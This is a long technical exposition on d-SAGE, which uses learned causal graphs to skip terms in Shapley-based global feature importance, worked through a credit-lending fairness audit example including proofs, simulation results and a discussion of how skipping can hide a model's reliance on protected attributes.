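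An independence test would make the same mistake at the usual 5% significance level. The G² statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, or 3.7, which gives a p-value of 0.16 with two extra parameters. PC would therefore delete the link at 5% but keep it at 20%. The BIC is stricter than either of these levels. For an arrow that adds two parameters, its penalty is equivalent to a significance level of 1/n, or 0.1% for 1,000 borrowers.

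The significance level and the penalty therefore control the same trade-off. A stricter setting of either removes more arrows, both spurious ones and weak but real ones, so the program skips more terms and is more likely to skip one that matters. In the example, cutting the penalty to a quarter of its value would be just enough to include the arrow at 1,000 borrowers.

Advice written for causal research tends to favour leaving out doubtful arrows. Huber recommends adjusting for the number of tests to avoid arrows that arise by chance, and acknowledges that this makes real effects harder to detect. In simulations by Kalisch and Bühlmann, 91% of the links that PC found were correct, a much higher share than for GES. They preferred PC for that reason, although the BIC-based methods found a high share of the true links. An auditor who plans to skip terms has reason to keep doubtful arrows instead,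 because missing arrows do more harm there than unnecessary ones.

### Continuous optimisation

In 2018, a method called NOTEARS replaced the step-by-step search with gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. It stores the strength of every possible arrow in a matrix W and uses a smooth function of W that is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles, so a program can adjust all the arrows at once. Many variants followed, some of which use neural networks to represent the effects. Most of the survey by Vowels and colleagues covers this work.

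Nazaret and Blei judged in 2025 that these methods handle more variables and denser graphs than GES but are not guaranteed to find the true graph. Neural methods have also been slow to be adopted for testing. Averin and colleagues found in 2026 that none of the seven software libraries they compared had a built-in machine learning test. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to prefer the older searches when deciding which features to skip.

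### The right independences, not the right arrows

Predicting the effect of a policy requires knowing which way the arrows point. For example, a lender considering paying for training courses needs to know whether higher income leads to repayment or is only correlated with it. The skipping rule uses only the d-separations, which can all be correct in a graph that is wrong about causes.

The course and voucher show how. With family wealth hidden, no directed acyclic graph fits exactly, and the best that a search can do is one of these:

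- course → income → postcode ← voucher, with an extra arrow from course to postcode
- voucher → postcode → income ← course, with an extra arrow from voucher to income

Both graphs are false as causal claims. The first implies that a training course changes where people live. But every separation in either graph is a true independence, although each graph fails to show one other independence. If the model was optimal, a program that used either graph would never skip a term wrongly.

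Chickering and Meek (2013), in *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks*, proved that GES returns a minimal independence map given enough data, even with hidden variables and selection into the dataset. The proof's main condition, called composition, is that a variable that depends on a group of others must depend on at least one of them individually. Composition fails, for example, if borrowers repay when their payday and due date fall in the same half of the month, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither date predicts repayment without the other, so a search that adds one arrow at a time adds neither. PC would delete both links in its first round.

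Chickering and Meek also tested GES on simulated data with the same structure as the course and voucher example, in samples of 10 to 655,360 records. GES was more likely to return one of the two best graphs when the sample was larger. But it chose the one with fewer parameters only about three-quarters of the time, however large the sample. That would discourage someone studying causes, but either graph is good enough for deciding which features to skip.

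Luther and colleagues rely on a similar result for hill-climbing, whose proof assumes faithfulness. They chose TABU because it did at least as well in their tests, but there is no equivalent proof for it. GES therefore has stronger theoretical support.

Even correct causal knowledge can make the learned graph's independences wrong. Suppose that the file lacks A, and the auditor correctly tells the program that neither income nor postcode causes the other, and that repayment, which comes last, causes neither. The program can then draw arrows only into repayment. It adds one from income, after which adding one from postcode gains nothing, so postcode has no links. The graph now wrongly separates postcode from repayment when nothing else is known. Without the auditor's instructions, the program would have drawn a causally false arrow between income and postcode but got the independences right.

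### One graph or many tests

Learning a graph lets an auditor use d-separation to answer every independence question instead of testing each one when it comes up. With 20 inputs, there are more than 10 million statements of the form "this input is independent of Y given that set". A graph over the same inputs and Y has only 420 possible arrows, and a greedy search has to rescore only the variables whose parents changed at each step.

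Luther and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated linear data with 99 inputs. For 100 random orders, 9,900 partial correlation tests took 72 minutes. Learning a sparse graph and querying it 9,900 times took less than half a minute, although the tests were somewhat more accurate. Some of the difference in time probably comes from the software. Averin and colleagues note that once the covariances are computed, each partial correlation requires only a small matrix calculation.

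Using the graph also avoids testing with many inputs treated as known, where tests are weakest. When the program adds inputs in random order, the average coalition contains about half of them, and a direct test has to treat all of those as known. A greedy search instead compares each variable with a few parents at a time, and d-separation extends the results to large coalitions. Errors in the graph carry over to those coalitions too. A wrong direct test affects one coalition, but if the search leaves out the arrow from postcode to repayment, the program may enter a zero for postcode in thousands of them.

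## Global Shapley attribution and the rule for skipping terms

SAGE divides credit among a model's inputs using a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a profit among players who earned it together, when the amount each one adds depends on who has already joined. Each player receives the average amount by which the profit rises when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies the rule to predictive models, with the inputs as the players and the improvement in the model's predictions as the profit.

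### From a model's errors to one number per input

A trained model expects a value for every input, so an analyst can't simply run it without postcode. SAGE deals with this by averaging the model's output over the values that the missing inputs might have, given the known ones. The set of known inputs is called a coalition, S, and the averaged model is the restricted model:

f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

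With nothing known, the restricted model predicts the same mean for everyone. With everything known, it is the original model. The value of a coalition is the fall in expected loss compared with predicting the mean:

v(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)]

Here ℓ is a loss function, such as squared error. The surplus of an input j is the further drop in expected loss when j joins the coalition S, v(S ∪ j) − v(S). A negative surplus means adding j raises the expected loss.

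An example model for the thousand borrowers from the lending graph takes ethnic group (A), income and postcode as inputs. It predicts 0.9 for high earners and 0.6 for low earners, their true repayment rates, and ignores ethnic group and postcode.

| Known | Prediction of the restricted model | Expected squared error | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0.804 north, 0.696 south | 0.1846 | 0.0029 |
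| A, with or without postcode | 0.84 group 1, 0.66 group 2 | 0.1794 | 0.0081 |
| Income, with or without the others | 0.9 high, 0.6 low | 0.1650 | 0.0225 |

The second row shows how the averaging works. In the north, 68% of borrowers are high earners, so without using income, the restricted model predicts 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.804 for a northerner.

The SAGE value of an input is its average surplus over all orders in which the inputs can join. Three inputs can join in six orders. The next table gives each surplus in ten-thousandths.

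| Order of joining | A | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, income, postcode | 81 | 144 | 0 |
| A, postcode, income | 81 | 144 | 0 |
| Income, A, postcode | 0 | 225 | 0 |
| Income, postcode, A | 0 | 225 | 0 |
| Postcode, A, income | 52 | 144 | 29 |
| Postcode, income, A | 0 | 196 | 29 |
| **SAGE value** | **35.6** | **179.6** | **9.7** |

Many orders share the same surplus, because it depends only on which inputs came earlier and not on their sequence. With d inputs, the average over orders is therefore the same as a weighted sum over coalitions:

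φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ j) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every subset S of the inputs other than j, and the weight of each subset is the fraction of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a certain set of fairness conditions, some of which matter for an audit. The values in each order add up to the total improvement, here 225, so the SAGE values do too, apart from rounding. Two inputs that determine each other exactly get equal values, even if the model reads only one of them.

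In the example, A and postcode get positive values although the model ignores them, because each is evidence about income when income is unknown. Covert and colleagues accept that an unused input can get a non-zero value, and suggest that this is sometimes desirable. But it means that an auditor can't tell whether the model reads an input, even from an exact SAGE value.

### Why the calculation is slow

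Twenty inputs form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions and can join in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so Covert and colleagues sample orders at random. Their program repeats these steps:

1. Draw a past record and a random order of the inputs.
2. Compute the loss from predicting the mean.
3. Add the next input in the order. Simulate the inputs that are still unknown many times, run the model on each simulated application and average the outputs.
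4. Compute the loss of this average, and credit the fall since the previous step to the input just added.
5. Return to step 3 until every input is known.

The average credit converges to the SAGE value as the number of records and simulations grows, if the program simulates the unknown inputs from their true distribution given the known ones. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions, so halving the standard error takes four times as many repetitions. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest SAGE values.

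Even one pass, for a single record and a single order, took about 10,000 model runs on the credit data, because there were 20 inputs and each step used 512 simulated applications.

Simulating the unknown inputs is often harder than running the model, because the right distribution changes with the coalition. For a northerner, the program should draw a high income 68% of the time. For a northerner in group 1, it should draw one 80% of the time. For normally distributed inputs, a formula gives all these distributions from the covariances. For categorical inputs, the analyst can train a classifier to predict the missing ones. Mixed data are more difficult. In *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, König (2023) describes the only general-purpose solution he knows, simulating one variable at a time, each given the ones before it. He expects the quality to fall quickly as the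 number of variables grows, because the errors accumulate.

This is why d-SAGE targets individual terms. Luther and colleagues spent about twelve hours on five SAGE runs for a dataset with only twelve inputs. Covert and colleagues had avoided most of this computation by simulating unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, but that changes what the values measure.

Using fewer simulations saves time but adds bias. If the program averages B simulated outputs, the expected squared error rises by the variance of the output given the known inputs, divided by B. In the lending example with 20 simulations, postcode's surplus when it comes first would average about 0.0019 instead of 0.0029. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, removes this kind of bias for a related measure by splitting the simulations into two independent halves, computing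 an error from each, and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one.

### When a surplus is exactly zero

The table of orders above has seven zeros. They are the same seven terms that the skipping rule leaves out when it uses the lending graph, so here skipping changes nothing. Luther and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the general condition:

*Let the loss be squared error or cross-entropy, and let f\* be the optimal predictor for that loss. If X_j ⟂ Y | X_S, then v(S ∪ j) − v(S) = 0, where v is the value function of f\*.*

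A model is optimal if no function of the inputs has a lower expected loss. This is a stronger requirement than being the best model of a certain type or the best that the lender could train. Under squared error, the optimal predictor is the conditional mean, f\*(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Under cross-entropy, it is the full conditional distribution, f\*(y | x) = P(Y = y | X = x).

The proof for **squared error** begins with the restricted model. Averaging a conditional mean over the unknown inputs gives the conditional mean given the known ones:

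f\*_S(x_S) = E[ E[Y | X] | X_S = x_S ] = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

So the restricted model is itself the best possible predictor from the inputs in S. Its expected squared error is the variance of Y that remains once those inputs are known, E[Var(Y | X_S)]. The surplus is the reduction in this variance when X_j joins, which the law of total variance turns into a single term:

v(S ∪ j) − v(S) = E[Var(Y | X_S)] − E[Var(Y | X_S, X_j)]
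= E[ Var( E[Y | X_S, X_j] | X_S ) ]

The last line measures how much the prediction varies with X_j when the inputs in S are fixed. If Y is independent of X_j given X_S, then E[Y | X_S, X_j] = E[Y | X_S], so the prediction doesn't vary with X_j and the surplus is zero.

**Cross-entropy** is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The averaging step works in the same way, so the restricted model gives P(Y | X_S). Its expected loss is the conditional entropy H(Y | X_S), which measures the remaining uncertainty about Y. The surplus is then

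v(S ∪ j) − v(S) = H(Y | X_S) − H(Y | X_S, X_j) = I(Y; X_j | X_S)

This is the conditional mutual information between Y and X_j, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent given X_S. For the thousand borrowers, the entropy of repayment (using natural logarithms) is 0.562 without any inputs and 0.499 once income is known, so income's surplus is 0.063 when it comes first. Adding postcode afterwards leaves the entropy at 0.499, so postcode's surplus is zero.

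A zero surplus also implies independence with cross-entropy, but it may not with squared error, because an input could change the spread of Y without changing its mean. This problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, because its mean determines its whole distribution. Either way, skipping a term requires only that independence implies a zero surplus.

Both proofs use optimality at the step where averaging f\* gives the best predictor from fewer inputs. Conditional independence then makes f\*_S and f\*_{S ∪ j} the same function, so their losses are equal. The argument extends to other losses with the same property. Covert and colleagues point out that these include every strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

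For any other model, the averaging step gives the mean *output* given the known inputs, E[Ŷ | X_S], which can differ from E[Y | X_S], so independence from Y doesn't guarantee a zero surplus. Covert and colleagues show that, for any model, an input's SAGE value is zero if the input is independent of the model output f(X) given every coalition. However, the learned graph doesn't include the model output.

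A nearly optimal model should come close to satisfying the theorem. Under squared error, if a fitted model converges to the optimal one, its SAGE values also converge to the optimal model's, according to *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) attributes the remaining error mainly to how much worse the restricted models predict than the best possible predictors from the same inputs, averaged over all coalitions.

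### The d-SAGE algorithm

The program takes past records, a model, a loss and a number of orders to sample. Luther and colleagues change ordinary SAGE in two places, at the graph in step 1 and the separation check in step 4:

1. Learn a directed acyclic graph G from the records, with a node for each input and one for Y.
2. Draw a random order of the inputs, and start with an empty coalition S.
3. Take the next input j in the order.
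4. Check whether S d-separates X_j from Y in G. If it does, enter zero for this term and go to step 7.
5. Otherwise, simulate the unknown inputs given those in S, run the model and compute the loss. Do the same with X_j known as well.
6. Enter the first loss minus the second.
7. Add j to S. If any inputs remain, return to step 3.
8. After the chosen number of orders, average all the entries for each input, including the zeros.

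In the order A, postcode, income, the program estimates a surplus for A, enters zero for postcode because A separates postcode from repayment, and estimates a surplus for income.

Step 5 estimates two losses for each term, while an ordinary SAGE program estimates only one new loss per input because it reuses the loss from the previous step. Suppose a program both reused losses and skipped terms. If it skipped postcode and then compared the loss with A, postcode and income known against the earlier loss with only A known, anything postcode contributed would count towards income. This does no harm if the skipped term is truly zero, but otherwise it makes the values for both postcode and income wrong, rather than postcode's alone.

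### Tests on simulated data

Luther and colleagues tested the method on twelve random graphs with 10, 20, 50 or 100 nodes and an average of two, three or four links per node. They generated normally distributed data with linear effects and chose one node at random in each graph as the outcome. They rescaled every variable to have about the same variance, because variances otherwise tend to grow along the arrows, which could bias a comparison of learning algorithms.

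The amount of time that skipping can save depends on how many terms the graph separates from the outcome. This share ranged from 15% to 96%:

| Nodes | Two links per node | Three links per node | Four links per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.6% | 35.7% | 28.3% |
| 20 | 76.5% | 62.3% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 55.6% | 27.4% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 55.2% | 15.1% |

Sparser graphs have more separations, but the saving also depends on the outcome's position in the graph. The outcome had only one link in the graph with 96.1% and seven in the graph with 15.1%. An auditor can't predict the saving from the number of inputs.

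Luther and colleagues measured how well the learned graphs matched the true ones by checking, in both graphs, whether a set S separates a given input from the outcome. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of separations in the learned graph that are true with the share of true separations that appear in the learned graph. A perfect score is 1. For graphs with two links per node, TABU search scored above 0.88 with 10,000 records. The 50- and 100-node graphs with four links per node needed about 100,000 records for reasonable results.

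Nearly all the errors were missed separations, and at 10,000 records there were almost no false separations. The simulation made false separations unlikely, though, because every arrow had a strength of at least 0.5 in absolute value before rescaling. The data therefore had few of the weak effects that learning algorithms tend to leave out.

The choice of questions also limits what we can conclude from the F1 scores. For the larger graphs, Luther and colleagues drew a million random questions, with every coalition equally likely. When there are 99 inputs, about 95% of such coalitions contain between 39 and 59 of them. SAGE samples every coalition size equally often, so about four-fifths of its terms fall outside that range.

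To test whether skipping terms changed the SAGE values, Luther and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on 8,000 records from each dataset. They ran SAGE and d-SAGE with the same feature orders, so any difference came from the skipped terms. The linear model is close to optimal because the best predictor for this kind of data is linear.

For the linear model, the differences were typically below 1% of the SAGE value. The largest difference that Luther and colleagues report for the leading inputs in the sparsest graphs was 2.7%, for an input with a small SAGE value of about 0.007. The true values of the skipped terms were mostly very close to zero, but not exactly zero, because both the model and the simulations came from limited data. Luther and colleagues argue that replacing such a term with zero can bring the estimate closer to the value for an optimal model.

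The saving in running time was about equal to the share of separations and was the same for both types of model. Learning the graph took between 0.06 and 40 seconds, which was negligible by comparison. Running times were estimated by timing 100 orders on one processor and scaling the result up to the number that SAGE needed to converge.

The differences were somewhat larger for the random forests. Luther and colleagues conclude that d-SAGE is also useful for models that are close to optimal. The forests were close to optimal in most cases. On the 10-node graph with two links per node, for instance, the forest explained 46.6% of the variance in the outcome and the linear model 49.5%. The gap was largest on the 10-node graph with three links per node, where the forest explained 51.7% and the linear model 61.6%. These forests made ordinary prediction errors. None had a deliberate penalty like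 the lender's deduction for southerners, so the experiment doesn't show how d-SAGE treats one.

**Would direct independence tests do better?** Luther and colleagues' comparison with partial correlation tests, for 100 random orders, covered all twelve datasets. Using the graph was between about 70 and 350 times faster. The accuracy of the two approaches was similar on small graphs but not on large ones:

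| Dataset | Graph: time | Tests: time | Graph: correct | Tests: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes, two links per node | 0.2 s | 47 s | 100% | 100% |
| 20 nodes, four links per node | 1.8 s | 163 s | 100% | 98.8% |
| 50 nodes, four links per node | 8.0 s | 18 min | 84.5% | 94.0% |
| 100 nodes, three links per node | 35 s | 72 min | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| 100 nodes, four links per node | 61 s | 72 min | 90.2% | 91.6% |

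The tests were more accurate on six of the twelve datasets, the graph was more accurate on three, and they tied on three. The percentages combine missed and false separations, so an auditor can't tell from them how often either method would hide a dependence by reporting a false separation. The comparison also favours the tests, because partial correlation suits this kind of data, while real credit files would need slower or less powerful tests.

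### Checking the skipped terms

Luther and colleagues warn that if the model isn't optimal, skipping may add bias by leaving out nonzero terms. They advise users to check whether the skipped terms are zero. In their own experiments, they did this by computing every skipped term, which is fine for research, but an audit that did the same would save no computation.

An auditor can save computation by checking only a random sample of the skipped terms. If none of 300 sampled terms differs noticeably from zero, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all skipped terms do. The sample could still miss a few large terms that matter, so the auditor should sample separately for the protected attribute and any suspected proxies.

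Another check needs no simulation of unknown inputs. True SAGE values add up to the total improvement, which is the loss from predicting the mean minus the loss of the full model. Both losses are easy to compute from past records. If the program estimates the other terms accurately and doesn't carry old losses past a skipped term, any shortfall or excess in the d-SAGE total equals the sum of the skipped terms in each order, averaged over orders. A clear mismatch therefore proves that some skipped terms weren't zero, but nonzero terms can also go undetected because positive and negative ones can cancel.

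### Other ways to save time

Since d-SAGE appeared, several researchers have sped up Shapley calculations without assuming that any term is zero. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that Shapley values also solve a weighted least-squares problem. They are the numbers, one per input, whose sums best match the values of the coalitions. It solves this problem for small random batches of coalitions and blends each solution into a running estimate.

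On a German credit dataset, the more stable version of d-SAGE took 18 seconds on average, compared with 61 for SAGE. On Airbnb listings it took 5 seconds instead of 33. Its results correlated with SAGE's at 0.95 or higher on all four datasets. However, both programs simulated unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, so we can learn little from these times about the kind of SAGE that d-SAGE speeds up.

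In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) combine regression with random sampling. Their method can use any family of functions whose Shapley values are easy to compute, not just linear ones. Its error can be 11 times lower than that of the most popular sampling method for explaining individual predictions.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, reduce the computation needed for the restricted model itself. They use TabPFN, a neural network already trained to make predictions from tables of data. It can estimate the average output for a new coalition from example records, without retraining. In most of their tests it was the most accurate method, and in the rest it was marginally worse than the best but took a fraction of the time. They explain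 individual predictions, but SAGE needs the same averages.

Software for conditional SAGE is now available too. *xplainfi* (2026) presents an R package that computes SAGE with either way of simulating unknown inputs. Gnasso notes that the package doesn't give confidence intervals for SAGE values, because nobody had established how reliable they would be. He provides intervals for a similar measure of how well the known inputs predict the model output instead of Y. In simulations with 500 records, his 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time.

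A causal graph can also save time by letting a program reuse results. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) studies a value function based on what would happen to Y if someone set the inputs to chosen values. It uses the graph to reduce each coalition to the members that matter, so the program can reuse one result for every coalition that reduces to the same set. Similarly, the eight coalitions in the lending example have only four different values, because postcode adds nothing to a coalition that contains A, and neither adds anything to one that contains income. Like skipping, reuse can give wrong attributions if the graph is wrong.

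König, one of the developers of d-SAGE, suggests using the graph to improve the simulation of unknown inputs. In the lending graph, income is independent of postcode given A, so a program given both A and postcode can simulate income from A alone. The distribution is easier to learn with fewer variables to condition on. König leaves the idea for future work, but it would suit an auditor better than skipping because it relies only on independences among the inputs. If those are correct, the restricted model stays exact even when the lender's model is far from optimal.

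## Why skipping hides reliance in a model that is not optimal

Suppose the learned graph is correct and the program simulates unknown inputs perfectly, but the lender's model is not optimal. The model starts from the true repayment rate for each income band, 0.9 or 0.6, and subtracts 0.2 for anyone in the south. Its inputs are income and postcode, and the borrowers are the thousand who fit the lending graph. With only income known, the expected squared error is 0.1763. Adding postcode raises it to 0.1850, so postcode's surplus is −0.0087. d-SAGE enters zero instead, because postcode is independent of repayment given income.

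### The size and sign of a skipped term

The same thing happens with any model f and any coalition S for which X_j ⟂ Y | X_S. When j joins S, the squared error for one person falls by

(Y − f_S)² − (Y − f_{S∪j})² = 2(f_{S∪j} − f_S)(Y − f_S) − (f_{S∪j} − f_S)²

The surplus is the expected value of this expression. Among people who share the same values of X_S, f_S is constant, f_{S∪j} varies only with X_j, and X_j carries no information about Y. The expected product in the first term is therefore a product of two expectations. One of them is zero, because averaging f_{S∪j} over X_j gives f_S. That leaves

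v(S ∪ j) − v(S) = −E[Var(f_{S∪j} | X_S)]

The skipped term is zero or negative, and its size is how much the output varies with X_j once X_S is known. For the lender, 32% of high earners live in the south, so their scores have a variance of 0.2² × 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.0087, and the variance is the same for low earners. An optimal model's output would not vary with X_j once X_S is known, which is why Theorem 1 gives zero.

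The lender's surplus is negative because, without postcode, the restricted model spreads the penalty evenly over everyone in an income band. With postcode, the full model shifts scores for a reason unrelated to repayment, which only adds error. SAGE can detect this because it keeps the fitted model fixed, as *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* points out. A method that trained a new model for each coalition would compare the best predictor from income with the best predictor from income and postcode, and would find no difference, however the deployed model used postcode.

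A skipped term also can't be negative by more than the model's excess loss, the amount by which its expected squared error exceeds that of the optimal predictor. The optimal predictor's output, averaged over the unknown inputs, doesn't change with X_j here, so any change in the model's averaged output must come from the difference between the two models. Averaging over the unknown inputs can't increase the mean square of that difference. The lender's excess loss is 0.1850 − 0.1650 = 0.02. This limit explains why skipping did little damage in Luther and colleagues' experiments with nearly optimal models.

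For **cross-entropy**, the sign follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Let f_S(y) be the probability that the restricted model gives to outcome y. Then

E[log f_{S∪j}(y) | X_S] ≤ log E[f_{S∪j}(y) | X_S] = log f_S(y)

Because X_j is independent of Y given X_S, this average over X_j uses the same weights for every outcome. The surplus is the expected value of the left side minus the right side, so it is zero or negative. It is zero only if the predicted probabilities don't vary with X_j. For the lender's postcode term, the surplus is −0.019. Jensen's inequality gives the same sign for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as absolute error.

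With a correct graph, skipping can only raise an input's reported value. It leaves out the part of the model's behaviour that doesn't help prediction, which is often what an auditor is looking for.

### A model that uses the attribute and gets a zero

In the lending example, d-SAGE still gives postcode a small negative value, because it calculates the term in which postcode joins first. In other cases, no sign of the reliance remains. Let A be a continuous protected attribute, such as age, and let X be another input. Both are standard normal, with correlation 0.5. The outcome is Y = X + noise, where the noise is independent of A and X, so A ⟂ Y | X.

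The deployed model is f = X + 0.5A. It was optimal in an earlier population, where A affected the outcome. Another model, f = X, is optimal now and does not use A. The noise adds the same amount to every loss, so it cancels out of v.

| Known | Output of f = X + 0.5A | v | Output of f = X | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0.5A | 0.25 |
| X | 1.25X | 0.9375 | X | 1 |
| A and X | X + 0.5A | 0.75 | X | 1 |

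The first row has a zero even though A helps predict Y when X is unknown. The best forecast from A alone is 0.5A, but the deployed model's average output is A, which is twice as large. This overshoot exactly cancels the benefit of knowing A.

For the deployed model, A's surplus is 0 when it joins first and 0.75 − 0.9375 = −0.1875 when it joins after X. Its SAGE value is the average, −0.094. d-SAGE skips the second term, so its value for A is 0. Both methods give X a value of 0.844.

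For the model that ignores A, the two surpluses are 0.25 and 0, so both methods give A a value of 0.125. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises Shapley values for crediting unused inputs in this way. An auditor who took a higher value to mean more reliance would wrongly conclude that the model that ignores A relies on it more than the model that uses it.

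Replacing the 0.5 with other coefficients c, so that f = X + cA, gives the following values for A:

| c | SAGE | d-SAGE | E[Var(f \| X)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.070 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | −0.094 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 1 | −0.750 | −0.375 | 0.750 |

These values depend on c only through c², so a penalty for high values of A gives the same result as an equal bonus. Even calculating every term can miss reliance, because the exact SAGE value passes through zero when c is about 0.38.

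The zero at c = 0.5 is a coincidence because it requires the term for A joining first to be zero as well. But if A and X were uncorrelated, the graph would separate A from Y whether A joined before or after X. d-SAGE would then assign A zero for every c, while SAGE would assign it −c².

### How models come to rely on inputs that don't help

**Population shift** is the cause in the example above. Suppose A is age, and older borrowers used to receive a pension supplement that helped them repay. The government has since ended the supplement, but nobody has retrained the model. A graph learned from recent records is correct about repayment today, but the model still raises older applicants' scores as it did before.

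**Overfitting** produces the same effect by chance. If a lender fits a linear regression on A and X to n records, the coefficient of A won't be exactly zero. The skipped term for A after X is then about −σ²/n on average, where σ² is the noise variance. If σ² is 1, this is −0.01 for 100 training records and −0.0001 for 10,000. More flexible models can overfit far more.

A model is **misspecified** when its form doesn't allow the right answer. Suppose that repayment rises with income but levels off at the top, and the lender only allows a straight line. If most top earners live in a few districts, adding postcode can make the model more accurate by correcting some of the error. The term that d-SAGE skips is still negative, because averaging out postcode at each income gives better predictions than the straight-line model with or without postcode.

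Even careful training on current data can produce models that score people differently but have nearly the same error. In the lending example, the optimal predictor has an expected squared error of 0.1650, all from variation that the inputs can't predict. Subtracting 0.12 from every southerner's score would raise the error by only 0.0072, or 4.4%, so most people would call the two models about equally accurate.

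Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, studied how much such models can differ. A Rashomon set is the set of models that predict nearly as well as a reference model. Fisher and colleagues measure an input's importance by scrambling its values across people and dividing the expected loss after scrambling by the loss before. They call this ratio model reliance, although it concerns accuracy rather than reliance in the sense of an audit. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio in a Rashomon set.

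They applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they trained models to predict its violent recidivism scores from public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They allowed models with a loss up to about 10% higher than the reference model's.

| Scrambled inputs | Reference model | Range across good models |
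|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of priors, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Some good models could therefore rely on neither race nor sex, while scrambling the two might raise the loss of others by as much as 56%. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one in COMPAS scores. This conclusion assumes that the set of good models includes one that relies on those inputs, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does.

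*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) examined records of 7,214 defendants from the same county, but with reoffending as the outcome. It found good logistic models and good decision trees that didn't rely on race. Race tended to matter only in models that didn't rely on prior criminal history.

Later work found that the choice of model type adds to the variation. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) searched across several model types, including neural networks, boosted trees and single decision trees, and kept models whose loss was within 5% of the best model's. On COMPAS data, having no prior offences was either almost irrelevant or almost the most important input for most models in a Rashomon set of decision trees. For most models in the mixed set, its importance was between 0.25 and 0.6 times that of the most important input.

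The importance of inputs also depends on how researchers count the models. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found that some trees in a Rashomon set are the same function written in different ways. Correcting for these duplicates substantially changed the importance of inputs on the COMPAS data.

Retraining alone can change which inputs a model uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tested input rankings from SHAP, which applies Shapley's rule to individual predictions. In 68% of 77 public datasets, the rankings were unstable when the same training procedure ran with different random seeds. They also proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained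 models. This gives a stable description of the training procedure, but an auditor needs to know about the one model the lender deployed.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) notes that traditional importance measures describe only the model they start from. This limits a scientist who wants to learn about the world, but an auditor is examining a particular model. Repayment records can't show which inputs that model uses, because many different models fit the same records. For the same reason, a lender may be able to switch to an equally accurate model that leaves out the protected attribute, and the auditor can recommend this. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) offers methods for finding the fairest models in a set of equally accurate ones.

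### Recomputing skipped terms

If the graph is correct and an auditor recomputes a sample of the skipped terms, a clearly negative result means that the model's output changes with the input in ways that don't help prediction.

A nonzero term doesn't prove that the model uses the input. If the penalising lender's file also includes ethnic group (A), the skipped term for A after income is −0.0023, although the model never uses A. This is because knowing A changes the estimate of postcode, and so of the penalty. A term can also be zero even if the model uses the input. For example, a lender might add points for women in one region and subtract the same number in another. If the two regions are equally common among men and women, the effects cancel whenever region is unknown.

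Both problems disappear when all the other inputs are known, so the auditor should always include that coalition in the sample. If the graph separates the input from Y given all the others, the skipped term is −E[Var(f | all other inputs)]. For A after X, this is the −0.1875 calculated above. The term is relatively easy to compute because the program has to simulate only one input.

### Comparing the totals

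The auditor can also compare the d-SAGE total with v of all the inputs. In the example with A and X, the d-SAGE values add up to 0 + 0.844 = 0.844, but v of both inputs is 0.75. The excess of 0.094 is half of 0.1875, because A comes after X in half of the orders.

If the graph is correct, every skipped term is zero or negative, so the errors can't cancel and the d-SAGE total is either right or too high. If the graph contains a false separation, the program may also skip a positive term, which lowers the total. If a second input had lost 0.094 in this way, the two errors would have cancelled and the totals would have agreed.

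In their one test on real data, Luther and colleagues may have skipped terms that were positive. They predicted nicotine use with logistic regression and used the graph to skip about 38% of the terms. Most values hardly changed, but the value for education fell by about a third. Skipping can't lower a value when the graph is correct and the simulations are exact, so a suboptimal model can't fully explain the drop. Either the graph contained a false separation or the estimates had errors.

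Random error can also hide a gap. With a noise variance of one and 1,000 records, the standard error of v for both inputs is about 0.094, as large as the gap. If the auditor puts each record through both orders, most of this error cancels, and the standard error of the gap is only about 0.015. Even a clear gap doesn't show which input is responsible, so the auditor would still need to examine individual inputs.
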